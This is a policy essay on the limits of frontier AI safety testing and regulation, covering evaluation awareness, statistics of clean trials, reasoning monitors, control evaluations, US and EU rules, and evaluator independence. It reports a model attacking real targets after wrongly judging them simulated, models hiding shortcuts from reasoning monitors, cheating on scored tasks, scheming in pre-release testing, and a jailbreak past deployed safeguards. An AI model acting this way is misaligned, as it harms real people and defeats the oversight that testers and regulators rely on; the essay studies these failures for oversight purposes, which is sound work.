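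AISI rightly asks readers to treat this with caution. The conditions were unusual, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible without leaving the permitted area. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the model had what it needed and behaved the same way.

Follow-up experiments make the behaviour harder to dismiss. Anthropic restarted several models from one point in the record of the incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in between 0 and 13%, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether going on would be harmful. When the researchers rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the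 rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would hurt real people. A test that only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong would therefore have rated it much better than its conduct deserved.

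Mythos 5 often reasoned, wrongly and on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Developers usually worry about the opposite case, in which a model correctly recognizes a test and behaves well because of it. This ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, makes good results in particular less trustworthy. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its own incidents as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Some of this drop may be real progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, and Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. AISI (2026) likewise found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

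This objection does much less to discredit bad results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. The case of Mythos 5 offers a practical reason to do so, since a model that can mistake the real world for an exercise may behave the same way in both.

Better test design can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that models could not reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they examined. That is much better evidence than a pass on a test that models can easily recognize. Later models may be able to tell these scenarios from real use, which would make a pass weaker evidence.

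### What 300 clean trials rule out

Suppose a tester puts a model through 300 trials and sees no failures. If the model failed in a fraction *p* of such situations, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1% that chance is about 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. This bound holds only if the trials are independent and representative of the situations the model will meet in use. Evaluation awareness can make them unrepresentative, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use.

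Now suppose the model recognises 80% of the 300 trials as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its real tendencies. The tester then learns nothing from those 240 trials about how the model behaves elsewhere. With only 60 trials left, the limit is three divided by 60, or 5%, which is five times as high as before even though all 300 results are still clean. In practice the position is probably worse, because testers may not know which trials the model recognised, and the ones it missed may be unlike real work.

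Even the original 1% is a weak guarantee for a system in heavy use. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could fail 10,000 times a day and still be within the limit. To lower the limit to one failure in a million tasks, the tester would need three million clean trials. More trials would not help with some failures. If a model would turn on its developers only once they could no longer correct it, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, no safe test could reproduce that situation, and the tester would have no representative trials from which to calculate a limit.

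Repeating a few scenarios many times has a similar weakness. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published rates at which models cheat, meaning that they pursue a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are useful for choosing between models, but less useful for predicting conduct elsewhere. Even if a model never cheated in any of the 25, and the scenarios were a random sample of everything it will meet, the result would still be consistent with cheating in about 12% of situations, however often the testers repeated each scenario.

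### How far a pass should move an estimate

A legislator will usually hear only that a model passed. How much this should reassure her depends on how dangerous she thought the model was beforehand and on how many dangerous models the test catches.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and the test catches 30% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. Out of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous. The test catches six of them, and the other 14 pass along with the 80 safe ones. So 14 of the 94 models that pass are dangerous, which means that a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to about 15%.

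False assurance is the gap between that 15% and what she concludes. If she hears "passed" and puts the danger at 2%, the gap is 13 percentage points. Even a poor test gives her no false assurance if she concludes 15%. In the table, her starting estimate stays at 20% and only the test changes.

| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous | False assurance if she concludes 2% |
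|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 18 points |
| 30% | 15% | 13 points |
| 60% | 9% | 7 points |
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.4 points |

These numbers are illustrative, and for real tests nobody knows the figure in the left-hand column. To measure it, researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous. They can train models to misbehave and check which methods detect it, and in 2025 AISI ran a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging. But a model trained to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one that misbehaves without anyone intending it.

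Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Five independent tests that each caught 30% of dangerous models would together miss about 17% of them, and a model that passed all five would have roughly a 4% chance of being dangerous. But if the model recognises all five as tests, they share a weakness, and the other four add little to the first.

In the worst case, passing a test gives no assurance that a model is safe. Suppose the dangerous models are also the best at spotting tests, so the test catches none of them, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. All 20 dangerous models then pass, along with 76 safe ones, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises slightly, to 21%. No published result shows that a real test behaves like this, but people who argue that testing could fail completely for a strong enough model have this case in mind.

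### Reading a model's reasoning and looking inside it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can examine that as well as behaviour. A person or another AI system can check it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes one way this can mislead. During a training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have greatly overestimated how well the training was working.

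Google reported this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so developers can avoid that mistake. The broader trend is harder to avoid. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could in principle do better than behavioural tests. Barnett and Thiergart attribute the limits of evaluation to the fact that it measures only what a model visibly does. If researchers could read a model's goals and abilities from its internal workings, it would matter less whether the model knew it was being tested. They can't yet do this. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete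 account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Researchers have had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### What tests can establish

These doubts don't apply to a failed test. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can break into a network like that one, whatever later tests find. But the demonstration is limited, because Zero Energy had no human defenders and a fault in its set-up gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's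 *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. It still urged organisations to strengthen their defences.

Tests can also support the claim that a weaker model lacks a particular ability, especially when it fails by a wide margin. If a model can't carry out the first steps of an attack, even with good tools and plenty of time, a better prompt is unlikely to get it through the whole attack, though it might if the model fails only at the last step. The same tests can rank models. AISI found that the best openly downloadable models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If people have already used a comparable model widely for months, with the same access and safeguards, regulators can consider what happened during that use as well as the test score.

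When a model is capable of harm, its developer can still argue that safeguards would stop it. Control evaluations test this claim by assuming that the model will try to defeat the safeguards. Testers play the model's part and see whether they can succeed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops these tests, compares them to bank security, where a bank expects a few dishonest tellers and makes it hard for them to steal. Anthropic's incidents give the approach some support. The company later found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main break-ins. But one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Control evaluations also depend on testers anticipating what the model might try, so they become weaker as models get better than people at finding ways around safeguards.

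The insufficiency premise also denies that developers can make a sufficiently capable model safe, but some of the evidence on this is encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training carries over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a separate test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants them to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. In its September review, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the kind of biased reasoning Mythos 5 had shown.

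When Kutasov and colleagues trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. A company could therefore train a model to pass a legally required test without making it safer elsewhere. New models also do not always behave better. In September 2026 AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Lindsey's December update says alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which is hard to reconcile with much optimism about *Teaching Claude Why*. The update and the paper are probably each right about different kinds of training, and nobody can yet predict which kind will carry over to a much stronger model.

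### Where the insufficiency premise holds

The premise is strongest as a claim about what anyone can show. In November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister that current safety techniques have significant limitations (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI's research director, Geoffrey Irving, made much the same point in August 2024, writing that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the day. Models have become far more capable since then, and the gap he described remains.

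A lack of evidence that a method will work isn't evidence that it will fail, so the claim that no existing technique can *make* such a model safe goes beyond what anyone knows. But people who put the burden of proof on developers need only claim that no existing technique can *show* that the model is safe.

For models well behind the frontier, the premise is mostly false. Testers can give good reasons to believe that such a model lacks a specified dangerous ability, and months of public use of similar models provide more evidence. For today's frontier models, whether the premise holds depends on the safety claim being made. Developers can no longer argue that the strongest models are too weak to be dangerous in cybersecurity. A developer can still make a reasonable case that its safeguards will stop most ordinary criminals, provided testers have had better access to the model than the criminals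 will, but it cannot make a comparable case that the model will behave well through long, unsupervised work in situations nobody tested.

The premise holds for autonomous harm by models substantially stronger than today's. Testers would have to rule out routes to harm that they may be unable to imagine, in a system that may detect when it is being tested, and they may have no chance to learn from the first serious failure. The premise holds less firmly for misuse, because testers might keep their advantage over human attackers if companies prevent theft of the models and pay for thorough testing. Nobody can say exactly how capable a model must be before the premise applies, and better interpretability could change that threshold. But unless the methods improve faster than they have since 2024, the premise will hold for a growing share of the models that a frontier law covers.

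## Judging who tests and what follows a bad result

Catching a dangerous model helps only if somebody acts on the result. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous and the test catches 18 of them. If developers hold back every model that fails, about 2.4% of the models they release are dangerous. If they release the failures too, the figure is still 20%. A legislator who knows that the law requires the test and assumes that failing it stops a release will think the figure is 2.4% in both cases. In the second case her false assurance is almost 18 percentage points, even though she is right about how good the test is.

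If the test caught only 30% of dangerous models, she would expect 15% of released models to be dangerous, and she would be off by about five percentage points. So when nobody has to act on a bad result, a better test can create more false assurance than a poor one. Companies do act on some bad results even when no law requires it. If they held back half of the models that failed the good test, about 12% of those released would be dangerous, and she would be off by about ten points. Publishing every result would also help, because she could then check whether a given model had failed.

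A tester who depends on the company can do similar damage. Suppose a test catches 12 of the 20 dangerous models, but the tester worries about losing access to the next model and plays down half of those findings. A model that passes then has a 15% chance of being dangerous instead of 9%. Readers of the reports can't detect this, because a finding that has been played down looks like a pass.

### What the current rules require

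American frontier developers face four main sets of rules. Two are state laws: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The third is the European Union AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which applies to any company that puts one on the European market. The fourth is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

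| Regime | Whom it binds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models in New York | Much the same, but incident reports are due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Bars developers who have not filed a disclosure statement or paid their fees; nothing tied to a test result |
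| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate and red-team the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model; no express power over training or purely internal use |
| June executive order | Federal agencies | Build a classified test of hacking ability; offer developers a voluntary review | None | None |

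Under SB 53, a bad result can have a legal consequence only through the company's own framework. If the company promises there to withhold a model that crosses some threshold, releasing it anyway breaks the law. But the company writes that promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties, which takes in more than $500 million a year.

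The law does not require an outside test. A large developer has to describe its approach to using third parties and, at each release, say how much they took part, but apparently it could truthfully answer that none did. One clause directly addresses false assurance by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The clause should deter lying, but it will not do much about honest overconfidence.

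The 10²⁶ threshold may also miss many of the models legislators had in mind. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Neither state's law would count such a model as a frontier model, however capable it was. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The lower European threshold is likely to catch more of these models.

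Both state laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. Most must involve a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack, so whether a developer would have to report a similar attack probably depends on how lawyers read the provision on deception.

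New York nearly had a much stronger law. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the text with something nearer to California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the law firm Wiley. The act now bars a company from developing or operating a model only if the company has not filed its disclosure statement or paid its share of the costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add requirements, but these too would concern reporting.

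Of the four sets of rules, only the EU's connects an evaluation to a power to take a model off the market. The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access they need. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one faces the fine in the table. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge whether it will use them.

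Its power covers models on the market. The attacks of summer 2026 happened before any outsider had access to the models, as MacCarthy and Beier stress, so a recall would have come too late to prevent them.

Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing, but that clause doesn't limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

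Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will start designating organisations to verify AI risks.

### Whether an outside test has ever stopped a model

Alfour was close to right in claiming, in March 2026, that no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model. The best counterexample is probably from May 2025, when Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had tested an early version, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic released a later version, which it believed had largely overcome the problem. This is a weak counterexample because Apollo's advice wasn't binding and the version it tested was unfinished.

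A stronger counterexample came in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners doing defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received an order on 12 June barring every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

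The evidence was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and all eight models the company tried could write the same exploit code. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so the public has mostly heard one side. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely came from the Commerce Department under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips, but never one this broad.

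No mandated test played any part. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and private testers voluntarily red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for weeks. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic decided to launch partly because of these results, and the government overrode that decision three days later because of one report from outside the testing programme. The suspension may have been a false alarm, or the testers may have missed something that mattered. Outsiders can't tell which without the government's reasons, so it is hard for them to learn from this case how much to trust the next test.

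The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, in The Straits Times, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which mentions the company's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. If a formal test affected the outcome, it helped return the model to sale.

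OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. The company had spent a month previewing the model with the government and had not expected severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had limited the launch at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked for the limits because they wanted to test new models' security before a wider release, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

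The delay lasted 13 days. When it ended, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). So officials had held back a release without claiming any power to do so or publishing a test result. In one respect this is closer to what opponents of current practice want than anything in the four sets of rules, because the release was delayed while the government tested the model. But OpenAI had no published standard to meet. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whose essay carries a note that it does not give OpenAI's views, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary scheme had become licensing in practice, and that the administration did not know what would satisfy it.

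OpenAI's own pauses went further than either government action because they affected training. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI describes the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

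OpenAI made both decisions to pause on its own authority and could end the pauses the same way. The September pause followed an incident, not a failed test. Outside evaluators examined the Hugging Face attack, but METR published its investigation on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the first pause. METR might have shared its findings with the company earlier.

Alfour's claim is therefore no longer true if "outside evaluation" includes the Amazon report, as it seems it should. Still, no legally required test has stopped an American frontier model. People who favour a mandate can reasonably say that this is because no American law connects testing to stopping a model. The Economist argued, in an editorial carried by Mint, that the administration had used the only power it had. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that would let the government block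 unsafe releases on clear technical grounds. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

The episode also counts against one form of the worry about false assurance. Weeks of red-teaming before the launch had found no universal jailbreak, yet officials still acted against Fable 5 within days of its release, so they evidently did not treat good test results as conclusive. They were acting under no mandate, though, and an official who had formally approved the model might have found it more embarrassing to change course.

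### Who controls the testers

In the United States, nobody outside a company can test its unreleased model without the company's consent. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that METR gets early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while organisations that have no relationship with the companies often can't get full access. Even CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had them with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. So the reports that legislators read come from testers the companies were willing to let in. This could bias the evidence even if every tester were scrupulous, because companies can stop inviting the ones who cause trouble.

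Some evaluators depend less directly on AI companies' money than critics assume. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Relying on companies for computing power can also make evaluators dependent on them, whether the evaluators are nonprofits or governments. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic promised the US government significant computing power for testing and staff to work alongside government evaluators.

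There is good evidence from another industry that how testers are paid affects their results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

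The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also relied on repeating a measurement, which is easier to do with chimney smoke than with a model's tendency to misbehave. Still, its results make it hard to argue that professional pride alone will keep a dependent auditor honest. Companies can still help pay for oversight without choosing who does the work. New York, for example, will charge large developers a share of its new regulatory office's costs.

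Companies have also had a say over what evaluators publish. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the text. By autumn 2026 the terms had improved, at least for the testers with the most access, because both companies had begun hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access.

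Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have employee-like access, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

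On paper, METR has the stronger position at Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangement involves four separate organisations, so a mistake or conflict of interest at one should matter less. The limit on scope seems more worrying than the redactions. If a company removes a paragraph, the evaluator knows what was in it and can object, but a question outside the agreed scope may never be answered. Delay matters most just before a launch, because a report that appears a month afterwards can't affect the decision to release.

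METR now works inside both companies, so it is well placed to notice when one is doing worse than the other, but it also has more access to lose. Goodfire has an unusual tie to Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025, and it now assesses Anthropic's main rival.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, are there by law and work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the company and, within the agreed limits, the public, but has no legal power to stop a training run or a release.

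Even bank examiners' powers have not always been enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had found.

Staff move between evaluators and companies because most people who understand frontier models have worked at a company that builds them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving of AISI worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. A rule against hiring from companies would leave evaluators with few qualified people. Requiring staff who leave an evaluator to wait before joining a company they tested would do less harm. Federal law already bars senior bank examiners, for a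 year after they leave, from taking a job with a bank they recently examined.

Government testers answer to politicians, so they may be independent of the AI companies and still be unable to do their job. Ball writes that CAISI got a new director in 2026 who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired him within days. CAISI's staff were also reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the period after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

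Evaluators answer the charge of dependence partly by pointing out that they take no fees and disclose the conditions they worked under, as METR did for GPT-5. They also point to their published work, which includes embarrassing findings. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack described models looking for clues about how OpenAI was grading them, and AISI published an account of harmful behaviour in its own laboratory. This is decent evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that evaluators routinely suppress bad news. It doesn't show how often they softened their wording or avoided a question, and nobody has run anything like the Gujarat experiment on AI evaluators.

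The case for independence therefore shouldn't rest on anyone's character. With a legal right of access, a tester would not have to please the company to get the next model. Some proposals call for an industry-run body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart make the related point that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with this backing.

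### Signs that a regime certifies without constraining

Someone reading a bill, or looking back at a few years of a law's operation, can check for some specific warnings.

- **No result is bad enough.** The text describes tests, reports and frameworks in detail, but a reader can't find any result that would make a release unlawful. Both American state laws fail this check unless the company has volunteered such a rule in its framework.
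- **The threshold moves after the test.** If a company can see a bad result, raise its threshold and publish the explanation later, the threshold constrains very little. A rule that changes apply only to models whose testing has not begun would fix this.
- **Enforcement actions are all about paperwork.** Fines for late or missing documents are normal in a new regime. After several years they suggest that the regulator either lacks the power to challenge a company's judgement about risk or prefers not to.
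- **Tests never change a plan.** A record with no formal rejections is ambiguous, because companies may withdraw a weak application or fix a model before anyone rejects it. The more telling record is one in which no test has delayed a launch, limited internal use or made a developer add a safeguard.
- **The power begins at release.** A company can then train a model and use it to help build the next one before any regulator may object.
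- **Testers can't say what they were unable to check.** Under SB 53, a company that redacts its own safety documents must describe and justify the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. The law has no matching rule for reports by outside evaluators, so a company's edits to those can remain invisible unless the contract lets the evaluator disclose them.

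## Judging whether a mandate weakens the pressure to stop

A testing law that constrains nobody could still make a halt less likely if people who would have demanded one conclude that the government is already dealing with the problem. Opponents of mandates tend to assume people will react this way. Social scientists have tested versions of this assumption, mostly on environmental policy, and their results conflict. None of the main experiments concerned AI, so applying findings about carbon taxes and insecticides to AI takes some judgement.

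Groups may also react to a mandate in different ways. Voters might worry less, legislators might move on to another subject, investors might put more money into AI, and companies might cite their compliance when they argue against further rules. Researchers know far more about public opinion than about how the other three groups react.

### What experiments have found about voters

Supporters of a mandate often hope that a small step will lead to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect when it happens in individuals. In a 1966 experiment, 76% of Californian householders who had agreed to display a tiny road-safety sign later agreed to put a huge, ugly one on their lawn, compared with 17% of householders who had received no earlier request.

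Later results were much weaker. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled more than 120 experimental groups and found a real but small effect. Nearly half of the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis from 1984, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all participants in an experiment agreed to the larger request, that correlation would mean the agreement rate was about 17 percentage points higher among those who had received the small request first.

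The same paper found a similar correlation, 0.15, for the opposite tactic of asking for something large, being refused and quickly asking for less. Both tactics rely on asking someone personally, and a voter who reads that Congress has passed a testing law hasn't agreed to anything. This research therefore gives little support to the hope that a mandate will lead voters to support a halt, or that demanding a ban will make a mandate easier to win.

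The best evidence for the opponents comes from six experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019. The researchers asked people to imagine being policymakers deciding whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could choose the tax or nothing. Others could also choose a mild measure, such as enrolling households in renewable electricity plans by default, either alone or with the tax. In some versions, everyone considered both policies and only the order varied.

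| People asked | Mild measure | Support for the tax alone, or asked about first | Support with the mild measure added, or asked about first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online participants | Green electricity default | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online participants | Green electricity default | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online participants, told more about the tax's costs | Green electricity default | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online participants, told more about the tax's costs | Green electricity default | 45% | 26% |
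| 400 online participants, told more about the tax's costs | Retirement savings default | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green electricity default | 76% | 59% |

The falls of eight and nine points could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. The retirement measure had no effect on support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The average fall across the environmental experiments was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

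In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% when people considered the green default first, and 72% when the researchers also explained how little the default would achieve. Support for the default hardly changed. This suggests that advocates of a testing law could avoid creating false assurance, without losing support for the law, by being open about its limits. But false assurance was only part of the problem, because some people knew that the tax would do more and still lost interest in it once they had a painless alternative.

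Companies' voluntary efforts may have a similar effect. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz report experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

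Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), Kim, Macey and Underhill ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. Telling people about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle-deposit law. For the second experiment they chose insecticides that harm bees, partly because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect there. Reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about three points out of 100. When they repeated the earlier experiment on industry-wide action, they found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than two points among participants who had taken in the information.

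Kim and colleagues also found a plausible reason for such small effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support for regulation. They also thought Walmart less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support and roughly cancelled out the first reaction.

A testing law might reassure people more than Walmart did, since it would cover every large developer and carry the government's authority. It might also do more to convince them that regulation is possible. But a carbon tax raises people's bills, whereas most voters would not expect a halt to cost them much personally. If people favor mild measures to avoid painful ones, they have less reason to do so with AI, at least until a halt threatens their savings or an AI tool they rely on.

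Participants in these experiments also read about the mild measure just before they answered, but most voters have probably never heard of SB 53. The drops of eight to 19 points in the table are therefore probably near the upper end of how much a real testing law would reduce public support for a halt, and it seems quite possible that it would have no effect.

### Legislators, investors and companies

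Legislators have limited time for any one subject, so passing a weak law might make them less willing to take up a strong one, even if public opinion never changed. The experiments give this worry some support. Malhotra and colleagues found the effect among officials, and many of the policy graduates in the table had held jobs that influenced public policy. But answering a hypothetical question is very different from deciding how to vote on a bill while lobbyists and colleagues press on both sides.

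The states' record is mixed. The pressure for legislation doesn't seem to have run out, since New York and Illinois passed laws after California did, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. But New York's final act replaced the legislature's ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models with text close to California's. California's weaker law probably made this easier by providing a ready-made compromise, though Governor Hochul might have insisted on changes anyway, given how hard the industry lobbied.

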